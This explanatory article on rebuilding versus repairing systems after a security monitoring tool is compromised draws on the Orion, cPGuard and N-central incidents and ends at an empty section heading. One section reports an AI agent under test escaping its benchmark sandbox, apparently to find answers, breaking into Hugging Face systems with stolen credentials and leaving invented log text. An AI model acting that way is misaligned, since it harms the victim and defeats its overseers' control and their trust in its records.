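# Rebuilding systems after the security monitoring stack is compromised: how trust is restored and verified

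## What a compromised monitoring tool puts in doubt

A monitoring stack is the set of agents, servers, log stores and dashboards that companies and government agencies use to watch their computer systems and detect intruders. Each monitored machine is a host, whether it is a physical computer, a virtual machine or a node that runs containers (packaged applications sharing one operating system). Intruders have good reason to attack the stack, because software that can inspect every host usually has the rights to change every host. An organisation that loses control of its monitoring stack may have an intruder on any of its hosts and has lost its main tool for finding out.

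### The parts and their privileges

Most monitoring products have the same main parts. An agent, a small program on each host, reads the host's logs, settings and running processes and reports them to a central server. The server applies rules to the reports, displays the results on dashboards and sends instructions back to the agents. A log store keeps the reports for staff to search later. The server also stores credentials (passwords, keys and certificates), which it uses to log in to machines and network devices without an agent and collect the same information. An update channel delivers new software versions from the vendor to the server, and from the server to the agents.

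On a Windows host, the monitoring agent often runs under Local System, a built-in account with almost unrestricted rights over the machine. SolarWinds' *Inherit credentials from nodes in SAM* describes this arrangement for the company's server monitor. Microsoft's *Low-Privilege Environments* explains why a comparable agent uses the account, which gives it every right it needs to discover what is on the machine and to run its rules, tasks and monitors. Administrators who prefer a narrower account have to work out those rights and grant them. The network probe described in N-able's *Windows probe required privilege levels* also runs as Local System unless the person installing it supplies a different account.

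The central monitoring server needs rights on machines other than its own. SolarWinds' *What privileges do I need?* tells customers to give the server an account with administrative rights on each Windows server it queries, because it has to reach the Windows services that report on the machine's state. The software keeps each set of credentials in a list for reuse. To install agents remotely on Linux, the server needs an account that can install software and create users. N-able's probe keeps its credentials in an encrypted file, among other places. Encryption protects them from someone who only copies the file, but offers much less protection against someone who controls the probe, because the probe has to decrypt them to work.

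The log store has less power over the hosts. It is sensitive because of the data it holds, and because whoever administers an ordinary log store can usually delete from it. The update channel replaces programs that already run with high privileges, and the replacements inherit those privileges. A customer who installs the tool has in effect agreed to run whatever updates the vendor sends.

Customers grant some of this access for convenience. According to Microsoft's page, they can use a low-privilege account on the newer versions of Windows it covers, and SolarWinds documents a workaround for customers who have no administrator account to offer. But many customers grant the broad rights anyway. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first issued in December 2020, reports that administrators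 commonly give the SolarWinds Orion monitoring suite "pervasive privileges" so that it can see into many kinds of systems.

### How a compromise spreads

An intruder who controls the central server or the update channel can push commands or software to the hosts. The agents run them because they are configured to accept instructions from that source. This route is fast and reaches every host with a working agent.

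Attackers can also use the credentials stored on the central server. A stolen password works wherever the account is valid, including on machines that never ran an agent, and it keeps working after the monitoring server is unplugged. For example, a flaw in FortiClient EMS, Fortinet's central server for the agents on employees' computers, exposed administrators' credentials, the inventory of managed machines, the security policies and the machines' certificates, according to Help Net Security's *Critical Fortinet FortiClient EMS bug under active attack (CVE-2026-21643)* (2026). Defused Cyber, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, reported in March 2026 that attackers were already using the flaw, though Fortinet had not confirmed this at the time.

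The two routes leave different evidence. Pushed software sits on the host, where an investigator may find it. A login with a stolen credential looks much like an administrator's ordinary login, so investigators have to notice that the account did something its owner would have no reason to do. CISA took account of both routes when it defined the network at risk from Orion as every host that shared a trust relationship or any account credential with Orion, which is a wider group than the machines Orion monitored.

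### The Orion compromise of 2020

Orion monitored the performance of networks and applications and managed the configuration of network devices, both on customers' premises and in hosted infrastructure. It was more a network-management product than a security product, but it had all the parts described above. US federal agencies and large companies used it widely.

*Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the SolarWinds attack unfolded. An intruder, whom the US government later identified as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, was inside SolarWinds' network by January 2019. The intruder subverted the company's process for building its Orion software and, from February 2020, placed malicious code in a file that went into Orion updates. Customers could download the tampered updates from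 late March to early June 2020. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, which computers use to check who published a program, so they passed that check.

The code opened a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access. Some of the affected servers contacted the intruder, who gathered information about each customer and chose which to pursue. The intruder then installed more malware on the chosen networks and sought longer-lasting access through legitimate accounts. A security firm found the first evidence of the campaign in November 2020, about eight months after the first tampered update went out.

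The number of victims depends on whether one counts downloads, installations or actual intrusions. In December 2020, SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 may have had the tampered version installed (Krebs on Security, 2020). SolarWinds later explained in an update on its investigation that the 18,000 figure came from download records, although many accounts had treated it as the number of organisations hacked. Some customers never installed what they downloaded, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the code could not contact the intruder. The number of installations is therefore below 18,000, but the company did not give a separate figure.

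SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers suffered a follow-on intrusion, which is well under 1% of the downloads. GAO repeats that estimate and cites a National Security Council official who said nine federal agencies were among those compromised. SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of DNS data, which records computers' lookups of internet addresses, and counted only intrusions through the Orion backdoor. CISA was also investigating break-ins that appeared to be by the same intruder at organisations that did not use Orion, or where nobody had exploited it.

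Most organisations that installed the tampered Orion update had no intruder to remove, so completely reinstalling their networks would have been expensive and unnecessary. But in December 2020 a customer knew only that it had installed the update. The intruder had chosen victims for their intelligence value, so the low rate of intrusion across all downloads was little reassurance to a government department. The data that eventually showed which customers had been hacked came from outside Orion.

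Attacks on such tools continue. In January 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported targeted attacks on Defused Cyber's decoy servers through a critical flaw in FortiSIEM, Fortinet's system for collecting an organisation's security logs and raising alerts. The flaw gave attackers full control of the system. The security company Huntress found that on 11 November 2026 an intruder pushed commands through ScreenConnect, a tool IT firms use to manage clients' computers remotely, and installed rogue copies of it on at least 288 machines in 48 organisations within about 90 minutes (Otto, 2026). ConnectWise, which makes ScreenConnect, found no flaw in the product and suspected third-party add-ons.

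### What is in doubt afterwards

Any host that the tool could command may now run software its owner did not install. *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, CISA's emergency order to federal agencies, initially told them to treat every host that Orion monitored as compromised. A routine inspection may not show whether a host is compromised. In the ScreenConnect case, the rogue copy replaced the real one and the machine, in Huntress's words, "still looks normal".

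The intruder may have every password, key and certificate that the tool used or stored, and may also have created new ones. CISA saw the Orion intruder add credentials to applications in victims' Microsoft cloud accounts, which gave continued access and left little evidence. Resetting only the credentials that existed before the intrusion would miss these.

Logs that passed through a compromised server may be incomplete or false, since whoever controlled the server could have altered them or stopped them from arriving. Fortune (2020) reported, from the findings of the security company FireEye, that the malware in Orion kept stolen data there and that the intruder's activity passed for legitimate traffic. Other records can fill some of the gap if they exist, but federal investigators often found that they did not, because agencies had preserved their data to very different degrees, according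 to GAO. Vendors cannot always help either. ConnectWise said in November 2026 that it cannot see what attackers do once inside customers' systems. Cybernews' *IT firms and their clients hit* lists ConnectWise's advice, which included preserving logs and investigating with separate security tools.

The absence of alerts is normally some evidence that nothing is wrong, but not when an intruder controls the monitor and can suppress its alerts. Suppose a working monitor would catch nine in ten intrusions within a week and rarely raises false alarms. A week without alerts then cuts the odds of an intrusion to about a tenth of what they were. If the intruder can suppress alerts, such a week is just as likely with an intruder as without one, so it doesn't change the odds.

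Some flaws add to the doubt because attacks that exploit them leave little to detect. Help Net Security's *PoC exploit for critical FortiSIEM vulnerability released (CVE-2025-64155)* (2026) mentions an earlier FortiSIEM flaw that apparently left no distinctive traces when exploited. Successful attacks using the January 2026 flaw do leave some in the logs.

In the Orion case, CISA went further and treated an unexplained stop in traffic as a warning. Some networks had been sending traffic to the intruder's servers, and it had stopped before 14 December 2020 without any action by the defenders. CISA placed those networks in its most serious category and told their owners to assume a compromise. The traffic might have stopped because the intruder had lost interest or had moved to another channel, and defenders could not tell which from the monitoring data.

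### Rebuild, repair, and what each takes on trust

Persistence is the hardest thing to rule out. The term covers anything an intruder leaves behind that restores access after a restart, a cleanup or a reinstall. It may be a program on a host or a credential in a cloud account that no work on the host will affect. More than a year after the Orion campaign was discovered, GAO wrote that CISA's work with agencies had given some confidence that the intruder was gone, but that undiscovered persistent access might remain.

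Rebuilding a system means erasing it and reinstalling it from a trusted source, often a known-good image, which is a stored copy of a system that its owner believes to be free of tampering. Huntress recommended a rebuild in September 2026, after an earlier wave of rogue ScreenConnect installations, but only for machines that already showed signs of compromise, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers use rogue ScreenConnect clients to spread malware* (2026). Repairing a system means removing the known traces of an intruder and keeping the rest. Repair is usually quicker and preserves more of the system's data and settings, but it can be only as thorough as the list of traces. A rebuild does not depend on that list in the same way, but it can also fail, as OpenAI's first one did in July 2026.

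Both depend on a root of trust, a component that people have to assume is correct because nothing beneath it checks it. Someone who reinstalls a server from an image trusts the image. If they check the image's digital signature, they still have to trust the vendor's signing key and whatever the vendor fed into the signing process. Orion's customers relied on that chain, and the backdoor reached them through it. An organisation always needs a root of trust, but it can choose one that is small and hard to tamper with.

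These doubts lead to three positions on how to restore trust. Advocates of rebuilding everything treat every host within the tool's reach as compromised until it has been erased and reinstalled, whatever the evidence about that host. Advocates of repair want to use independent evidence to establish where the intruder went, then clean or replace only the systems which that evidence implicates. Advocates of measurement would trust a system only after a separate machine has checked signed evidence of the software that system loaded against the values an untampered system would produce. They consider neither a reinstall nor an investigation that finds no compromise to be enough.

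## The case for rebuilding everything the tool watched

People who favor rebuilding every host point out that an intruder with administrator rights can alter any program on a machine, including the programs defenders would use to look for the intruder. A virus scanner, for example, usually gets its list of files from the operating system. A rootkit, which is malicious software that hides by changing what the operating system reports, can leave files off that list, so the scan can come back clean on an infected machine. A compromised monitoring server can give an intruder administrator rights on every host at once.

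### Johansson's argument

The best-known version of the argument is *Help*, a short essay for Microsoft's customers by Jesper Johansson, then a security manager at the company. *SANS ISC (once again) and Microsoft*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, dates the essay to 7 May 2004 and endorses its advice as best practice.

Most of the essay lists remedies that don't work. Patching closes the hole the intruder came through, but by then the intruder has probably made others. Removing back doors deals only with the ones somebody finds, and a search may turn up no more only because the searcher doesn't know where to look. Installing the operating system over the old copy fails too, because the old copy can give the installer false information about which files are there, and because back doors may sit in other software. Restoring from a backup requires one made before the break-in, but the intruder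 may have rewritten the logs that would show when the break-in happened. Johansson concludes that the owner of a fully compromised system has to "flatten and rebuild" it by reformatting the disk, then reinstalling Windows and the applications.

Johansson accepts a virus scan instead of a rebuild only if the owner can guarantee that a single known virus was the only thing on the machine, that it came with no back doors, and that nobody could have reached the flaw it used from the network. Some e-mail worms meet those conditions, but Blaster, a network worm of the period, did not, because anyone else could have come in through the same flaw. A hijacked monitoring tool even more clearly fails to meet them, because investigators may know exactly what the malicious code in the tool can do and still not know which commands the intruder sent through it, or to which hosts.

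The argument works against checks that run on the suspect machine. It is weaker against checks made from outside, some of which Johansson accepted in a follow-up essay. A network monitor can show what traffic enters and leaves the machine, unless the intruder has compromised the monitor too. An administrator can also start the machine from a read-only disc and compare its files with a snapshot from the day it was built. This shows what has changed, but a person must judge whether an intruder made the changes. An organisation whose monitoring stack is compromised may have lost network monitoring entirely, and it can compare files only if it stored snapshots beforehand where the tool could not reach them.

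### Required Action 4

In December 2020, CISA applied this reasoning to everything within a tool's reach. Required Action 4 of its *ED 21-01* told federal civilian agencies to treat every host that Orion monitored as compromised and to "assume that further persistence mechanisms have been deployed". Agencies had to rebuild those hosts from trusted sources and reset every credential that the SolarWinds software used or stored. They also had to defend against kerberoasting, a technique for cracking the passwords of Windows service accounts. For that, CISA required service-account passwords of more than 25 characters and pointed agencies to Microsoft's instructions for a double reset of the master password behind a Windows network's login tickets.

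Agencies could start on this only after removing every account the intruder controlled and every persistence mechanism they had identified. Otherwise, an intruder who still had an administrator's account could break into a rebuilt host as soon as it rejoined the network. An earlier step in the directive required agencies with the right expertise to copy the memory or disks of their Orion servers before disconnecting them. This copying has to happen before the rebuild, which destroys evidence.

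Required Action 4 covered every host on Orion's list, whether or not there was evidence against that particular host. CISA replaced it after 24 days, on 6 January 2021, with guidance that depended on forensic findings. The original order is good evidence of what CISA thought prudent in the first days of an emergency, but we can learn little from it about how a government-wide rebuild would have gone.

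### The Hugging Face rebuild

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, carried out a large rebuild in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into its production systems. OpenAI was testing the agent on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software, when the agent escaped its test environment. Hugging Face believes the agent was looking for the benchmark's answers.

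Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of its investigation. Responders recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Much of the record came from an outside machine that the agent had used as a base, and responders matched it against Hugging Face's logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, with 7,677 of the actions on 11 July. That day the agent installed self-restarting programs on eleven nodes and used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several internal clusters.

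Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). This made the investigation harder, because responders had to find the few successful steps among thousands of failures. Hugging Face called reconstruction by hand "impractical", in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the agent had also left thousands of lines of invented log text. Responders worked through the material with an AI model run on their own machines, after commercial models had refused to analyse attack code.

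Rob T. Lee, then chief of research at the training institute SANS, reported that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images because responders could not tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits. The benchmark, ExploitGym, is about breaking into software, so its leftover files naturally looked like an intruder's tools. For each suspicious file, responders could either study it to determine whether it was harmless or replace the machine it was on. Studying it took an expert's time, and mistaking a rootkit for benchmark code would have left it running in production. Replacing the machine made it unnecessary to identify the file. Hugging Face also wiped a core cluster as part of the response.

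Lee drew a general lesson: "Rebuilding from known-good images beats reconstructing a possibly hallucinated attack path." The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, gave the same advice in its briefing on the incident. Lee co-wrote the briefing and told readers to discount for that, so the two count as one opinion. That opinion is well informed, because the briefing draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team.

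Hugging Face, however, rebuilt machines and also reconstructed the intrusion. It needed to do both because wiping a machine doesn't reveal which passwords or files an intruder has already copied from it. The company also left about two thirds of its infrastructure in place, and it cleared its software supply chain by inspection. According to noze, reviewers found no unauthorised changes to the source code, and published images and packages matched their expected digital fingerprints. The company therefore rebuilt only where it couldn't read the evidence, and relied on the evidence elsewhere.

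The company went further with credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it revoked and replaced those it knew the agent had touched, began a wider precautionary replacement of its secrets, and advised users to replace their access tokens. noze's account supports the wider replacement, because a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that responders eventually recovered. They found the rest only after decoding the agent's traffic. Replacing only the secrets from the first search would have left the other three quarters in use.

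Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. The responders could not rule out compromise in a third of their systems, and responders with a compromised monitoring stack would have had even less evidence to work with.

### The arithmetic of many hosts

A small doubt about each host can add up to a large doubt about the network. Suppose each of 500 hosts has a 0.5% chance of holding persistence that nobody has found. A host would be at about that level if it started with a 5% chance of infection and then passed a scan that catches nine infections in ten. If the hosts are independent of one another, the chance that all 500 are clean is 0.995 multiplied by itself 500 times:

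0.995^500 ≈ 0.08

The chance that at least one host has hidden persistence is therefore about 92%, and on average 2.5 hosts have it. To get that chance below 5%, defenders would have to reduce each host's chance to about one in 10,000. That would be hard for a scan to establish on a machine that an intruder may have controlled.

The same numbers are a reason not to rebuild only some of the hosts when one foothold is enough to let the intruder back in. If a rebuild removed all persistence, which is not quite true because some kinds survive beneath the operating system, rebuilding 250 of the 500 hosts would lower the chance of a remaining foothold from 92% to 71%, and rebuilding the other 250 would lower it to zero. An organisation that stops halfway has therefore done half the work for less than a quarter of the protection.

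A full rebuild is worthwhile when the probability of hidden persistence, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of rebuilding.

p × L > C

Here p is the probability, L the loss and C the cost, including downtime. At $2,000 per host, rebuilding 500 hosts costs $1 million. If p is 92%, the rebuild pays for itself if a second intrusion would cost more than about $1.1 million.

That result depends heavily on hosts being independent, which real hosts are not. When one credential works on every host, an intruder can enter either all of them or none. At Hugging Face a single credential opened several clusters. In the Orion case the intruder pursued only a small share of the customers who had downloaded the tampered update. In such cases footholds are concentrated in some networks, and most networks have none.

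In the extreme case, all 500 hosts are infected together or not at all. Each host still has a 0.5% chance of infection, and the average number infected is still 2.5, but the chance that any host is infected falls from 92% to 0.5%. The loss that would justify the same $1 million rebuild rises from $1.1 million to $200 million. Actual networks lie somewhere between this case and fully independent infections, so an organisation that quotes the 92% figure without asking how its hosts could have been infected may badly overstate its risk. Whether hosts are infected together matters less if the damage grows with each infected host, as it might if every machine held its own secrets. The expected loss is then the same in both cases, and a rebuild pays once the damage per infected host exceeds $400,000.

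Advocates of a full rebuild can fairly reply that the 0.5% figure already assumes a scan that catches nine infections in ten. If the intruder could blind the scanner, a clean result is not evidence, and each host's chance of infection stays at 5%. The break-even loss then drops to $20 million, even if the hosts are either all infected or all clean. Because infections cluster, persistence on one host also makes infection more likely on every other host that shares its credentials, so a single confirmed find can justify rebuilding the whole group.

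### Cost and downtime

Johansson's readers immediately objected that they did not have enough backups to flatten hacked systems. The follow-up essay describes a workaround. The owner restores the last trusted backup to an isolated machine, starts the suspect machine from a clean disc, and copies its current data across. A comparison tool then lists every difference, and whoever is responsible for each piece of data must certify the change before it goes into the trusted copy. Johansson admits that the process is painful and slow. The main burden falls on people outside the security team, who may have to account for months of edits.

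In slides for the Black Hat security conference, LeMasters (2009) estimated that a complete offline rebuild takes one to four months, during which staff cannot work. Rebuilding while the network stays up keeps people working, but the theft of data continues and the intruder may retake the rebuilt machines. The slides also cite survey data for 2006 in which hacked companies spent an average of 4.7 million (presumably dollars) on cleanup, including lost revenue. Neither figure comes from a particular rebuild. The slides credit the offline method with "100% assurance", which is too generous given what can survive a reinstall.

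Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised nodes in about three days at most. The agent's last recovered action was on the afternoon of 13 July 2026, and the company announced on 16 July that it had rebuilt the nodes. The announcement doesn't give the number of nodes or the cost, and rebuilding the full third of the infrastructure may have taken longer.

Much of the difference between three days and four months probably comes from preparation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked. In such a system, operators always replace a server with a new one made from an image rather than modify it while it runs, so a mass rebuild is a larger version of a routine job. The idea of making reinstallation routine is old. Naraine's *Microsoft Says Recovery from Malware Becoming Impossible* (2006) reported a Microsoft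 security official's advice that businesses consider automating the wiping of drives and reinstallation of operating systems.

Automation lowers the break-even point. At $50 per host, rebuilding 500 hosts costs $25,000. Even if there is only a 0.5% chance that all the hosts are compromised, and otherwise none are, the rebuild is worth the money once a second intrusion would cost more than $5 million, compared with $200 million at the higher price. The objection still holds for machines that can't be replaced from an image, such as an old database server with years of data and no recent trusted backup. Shutting down such a server for weeks could cost more than the feared intrusion, so its owner has good reason to look for evidence of compromise before erasing it.

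## The case for repairing only what the evidence implicates

Advocates of repair argue that intruders often use only part of the access they have. They accept that an intruder in the monitoring stack could have reached every host, but rebuilding a host the intruder never touched takes as much work as rebuilding an infected one and removes nothing malicious.

### Why most hosts may not need a rebuild

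The Orion campaign is the best example in support of this view. CISA told senior managers in *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) that the intruder had pursued only a select group of the affected organisations, which fits SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100. Spies have reason to be selective because each extra host they touch gives someone another chance to notice them.

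But that estimate counts organisations and does not show that most hosts inside a hacked agency were clean. Other intruders have spread more widely. N-able's *N‑central Security Update* (2026) describes an attack on N-central, the company's tool for managing clients' computers, discovered on 31 July 2026 when a separate N-able detection service detected unusual activity at one customer. According to CERT.UG's *N-able N-central Authentication Bypass Exploited to Compromise Managed Endpoints via Cloudflare Tunnels*, the attackers moved from the N-central servers to all the machines those servers managed and left remote connections there that survive a restart. Such evidence implicates every host, so repairing only what the evidence implicates would take as much work on those networks as a full rebuild, or nearly as much.

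Early rebuilding also destroys evidence about other hosts. An investigator who finds a stolen credential on one server can look up where the intruder used it next. If someone has already wiped that server, the investigator may be unable to trace the intruder further, and the intruder keeps access to any compromised hosts that go unfound. The first notice in CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020), issued in December 2020, five days after the agency's emergency order, told departments not to rebuild servers that had run tampered versions of Orion until CISA gave permission. Departments first had to search those servers for traces of the intruder.

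Rebuilding also disrupts operations. Nevada took four weeks and spent $1.5 million to restore its state network after a ransomware attack in August 2025, according to Risky Bulletin's *Europol arrests payment service executives for role in credit card fraud ring*. Ransomware itself stops systems from working, so only part of that outage counts against rebuilding. After a compromise like Orion's, though, the systems still work, so rebuilding them would cause the whole outage.

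Hurried rebuilds can also introduce new weaknesses, and rebuilding many hosts from one image can copy the same mistake to all of them. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) notes that machines cloned from one image need their local administrator passwords changed individually afterwards. Until then, a password stolen from one clone may work on all of them. CISA also told agencies to check that freshly reinstalled machines had the latest security patches, since an image lacks any patches released after it was made. Old backups can reintroduce malicious code, so the December 2020 guidance had agencies label and isolate backups of the tampered Orion versions to prevent anyone from restoring them by accident.

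### How CISA narrowed the rebuild order

In January 2021, Supplemental Guidance version 3 replaced Required Action 4 and sorted agencies' networks into three categories based on what investigators had found.

| Category | What the evidence showed | What the agency had to do about Orion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network never used a tampered version | Upgrade to the corrected version and tighten its settings, if the agency wanted to keep Orion |
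| 2 | The network used a tampered version, but the malicious code at most made contact with the intruder's servers | Investigate, report the findings to CISA, then rebuild Orion and reset every account it had used |
| 3 | The intruder went further into the network | Investigate, keep the Orion servers disconnected, and consult CISA before rebuilding them |

To qualify for Category 2, an agency had to show by forensic analysis that the intruder had done nothing after the first contact, and tell CISA which methods it had used. The analysis covered memory, disks, network traffic and cloud accounts. Agencies without the skills for that had to at least search for the published traces of the intruder. Those that could do neither had to assume a breach and find a qualified outside firm with CISA's help.

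CISA later worded Category 2 more loosely on its public web page, to include any network where someone had identified the malicious code, whether or not the code had made contact. Under that wording, a network belongs in Category 2 until evidence of something worse turns up. Federal agencies still had to investigate, but a private company following the web page could more easily conclude that nothing had happened because it had found nothing. That mistake is the main danger of repairing only what the evidence implicates.

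In Version 3, CISA dropped the automatic rebuild of all the hosts that Orion had monitored, but it still required a Category 2 agency that wanted Orion back to rebuild the Orion servers. The agency had to install a new copy of Windows and a fresh copy of Orion from trusted media, and change every credential the old server had used. The rebuilt servers were not allowed to communicate with the internet. Their logs had to go to a separate store for at least 180 days, and the agency had to install later Orion updates within 48 hours of release.

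The guidance gives no reason for the change, but CISA knew much more in January than on the day of the emergency order. By 18 December it had established which Orion versions contained the backdoor, and it had been publishing traces for agencies to search for. The blanket order made sense when agencies had no good way to tell an affected host from an unaffected one, but rebuilding everything was harder to defend once they had one.

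Another obstacle was CISA's initial ban on installing new Orion patches, which left even users of untampered versions running software with known flaws. On 30 December, CISA announced that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, had examined version 2020.2.1 HF2 and verified that it eliminated the malicious code. Agencies still running untampered versions then had until the end of the next day to install it. Category 2 agencies that rebuilt had to use at least that version.

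The NSA's check covered only the known malicious code in Orion, so it could not show whether the intruder had moved from Orion to other hosts. CISA also warned that Orion might remain risky to run. The intruder had spent a long time inside the system that built the software and had probably learned enough to find flaws nobody else knew about. Agencies had to accept that risk to monitor their networks again.

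### Removing the intruder in one operation

CISA published its eviction guidance for Category 3 networks (AR21-134A) on 14 May 2021. These are networks that used a tampered version of Orion and show evidence of further activity by the intruder. CISA also recommended the guidance to any agency that found related activity but had never used Orion. The accompanying order set a deadline of 16 July 2021 and required agencies to complete the preparatory phase, called pre-eviction. Only agencies that found more of the intruder's activity during that phase had to carry out the eviction itself.

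Before eviction, investigators mostly trace credentials. They list every credential the Orion server stored or used and find the systems each one accessed. They treat those systems as suspect, list the credentials exposed on them, and repeat the search until it finds nothing new. An agency that can't confirm that all this activity was harmless must assume the intruder held the most powerful administrator's credential on the Orion server. Staff also inspect the settings of network devices Orion managed, including settings that would load at the next restart. They increase logging on hosts and close unnecessary routes through the firewalls.

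All planning has to stay off the compromised systems. CISA told agencies to use separate channels for messages and documents about the cleanup. The intruder had broken into victims' Microsoft cloud accounts, and CISA listed e-mail monitoring among the risks of an incomplete cleanup. An intruder reading the security team's e-mail could learn which backdoors the team had found and when it planned to act, and prepare a way back in.

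Piecemeal removal also warns the intruder. Suppose staff delete a backdoor on Monday and plan to change the administrators' passwords on Friday. The intruder sees the connection drop and has four days to install new backdoors that aren't on the investigators' list. According to CISA, fixing individual machines or accounts will probably not remove an intruder who holds an administrator's credentials. Defenders therefore have to leave known backdoors in place while they investigate, which can let a theft continue, and then remove everything together.

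To evict the intruder, staff first cut the network off from the internet, for three to five days by CISA's estimate. They begin the double reset of the master password behind Windows login tickets and, while the change spreads, delete the malware found earlier. They compare the software on network devices with the vendor's fingerprints and reload it where they can, remove suspicious second-factor login tokens, and rebuild the hosts that the evidence implicates. They then take back control of the administrators' accounts, change the remaining passwords and keys, clean up the cloud accounts, and restart every server and workstation. CISA insisted on this order because a new password typed into a machine that still holds malware may go straight to the intruder.

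Staff should reinstall any host that a known malicious action altered, but a reinstall may be unnecessary if the intruder only read data on the host and it shows no sign of alteration. Investigators must also treat a system as compromised if someone later entered it with an account exposed on a compromised machine.

That last rule can turn a limited repair into a full rebuild. Following the credentials leads to a small group of hosts if each administrator's account works on only a few machines, but it may implicate every host if one account works everywhere. In May, CISA advised that when an intruder has compromised administrators' credentials or forged logins, organisations should consider everything that relies on the same login system compromised. It added that for an intruder this capable, "a full rebuild of the environment is the safest action" in many cases. For the networks where the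 evidence was worst, this advice was close to the blanket order CISA had withdrawn in January.

CISA allowed an agency to keep part of its network online during an eviction, disconnecting only the compromised machines and accounts, if it could definitively identify all of them. But CISA also noted that an intruder using stolen credentials will often look like an ordinary user, so few agencies with a Category 3 network could have been confident of meeting that condition.

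### The cPGuard update of November 2026

In a recent case, a vendor applied both approaches at once. OPSSHIELD makes cPGuard, a security suite for Linux web servers. On 2 November 2026, an attacker placed fake updates in the storage OPSSHIELD uses to distribute new versions. About 2,950 customer servers installed one and ran it with full administrator rights, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*. The update ran a short script that collected password hashes (scrambled passwords), administrators' keys and command histories, and it left a hidden way to regain full control.

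In its *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), OPSSHIELD told customers to install an update that removed the known backdoor, reset local passwords from a trusted recovery environment, and replace database passwords, cloud keys and login keys. It did not recommend routinely reinstalling the operating system, but it called this advice provisional and said a rebuild might be appropriate if a customer could not establish a server's integrity. In a second notice, it told customers to rebuild from a backup made before 1 November if it had informed them that the attacker had logged in to their servers manually.

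OPSSHIELD took stronger measures on its own machines. It began rebuilding its billing, licensing and internal management servers from clean images and replaced every password and login key across its servers.

The difference is reasonable because most of the damage on customers' servers came from a script that OPSSHIELD could read, so it could work out what the script would change. On its own servers, a person had been giving commands, and the company's logs did not record the request that first gave the attacker access. Duggan (2026), in *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers*, reports that OPSSHIELD found two further backdoors on an internal server. A company that keeps finding new backdoors on a machine and can't say how the attacker got in has little basis for repairing it. The instruction to rebuild customers' servers after a manual login follows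 the same principle.

But the argument holds only for servers where nothing happened after the script ran. The attacker retrieved at least some of the stolen data and could have used it to log in. The advisory, dated 3 November Indian time, came at least 16 hours after the first installations, and many customers will have taken longer to change their keys. OPSSHIELD could warn only the customers whose intrusions it knew about, and it may not have been able to see a login directly to a customer's server with a stolen key. The backdoor was also a risk because web-hosting servers often run code for many clients, and one of those clients might have found it. Johansson raised the same problem about the Blaster worm.

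OPSSHIELD's first cleaning update missed a scheduled task that the script had left on customers' servers. The task was not on the company's first list of traces, and Help Net Security reports that the company needed a follow-up update to remove it. A customer who ran the first update and checked for every file on that list would have wrongly concluded that the server was clean. A reinstall on the first day would have removed the task even if nobody knew it existed.

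The timing is also uncertain. According to the later account, customers' servers installed the fake updates over a little more than 70 minutes, but the sample log in the first advisory shows five of the fake versions arriving over ten hours. The sample may only be an illustration, but a customer deciding whether a server was online while the fake updates were being distributed would want to know which is right. OPSSHIELD did warn that a missing log entry does not prove a server was unaffected, and neither does the absence of the listed files after cleaning.

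The difference in treatment is therefore justified for some customers. A customer has a reasonable case for repair if they hold login records outside the server, see no unexplained access after the update, and changed every exposed credential quickly. A customer who relied on cPGuard to notice intruders and kept the only logs on the affected server can't make that case and should rebuild. OPSSHIELD's exception for servers of doubtful integrity covers this second customer, but its advice assumes by default that a server can be repaired. It would be safer to make rebuilding the default unless the customer has records that rule out later access.

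### The records and the list of traces

Repairing only the implicated hosts depends on records that the intruder could not change. These might come from network equipment, a cloud provider, or a log store that the monitoring tool's accounts could not alter. Investigators use the records to decide which hosts to leave alone, so an intruder who can delete an entry may keep an infected host from being repaired. A false entry is usually less harmful, since it may only lead investigators to rebuild a clean machine.

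It also depends on a complete list of what the intruder left behind. Suppose an intruder has left k separate ways back in, and investigators have a probability q of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find them all is

q^k

If an intruder has five ways back in and investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Investigators would need a 99% chance of finding each one to reach 95% overall. In real searches, these chances are rarely independent. One discovery may lead to the rest, as when a decoded message names the other machines, which raises the overall chance above 59%. Investigators may instead all overlook the same place, such as cloud accounts, and then even a very thorough search of the hosts leaves the intruder with access.

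Repair makes more sense when the intruder had little time and acted through a script that investigators can read, and rebuilding does when a skilled person had months of access, as in the worst Orion cases. An organisation can decide in advance where to keep its records. If all of them passed through the compromised tool, it has no independent evidence to guide a repair and is in the same position as the agencies that CISA told to assume a breach.

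## The case for trusting only what can be measured

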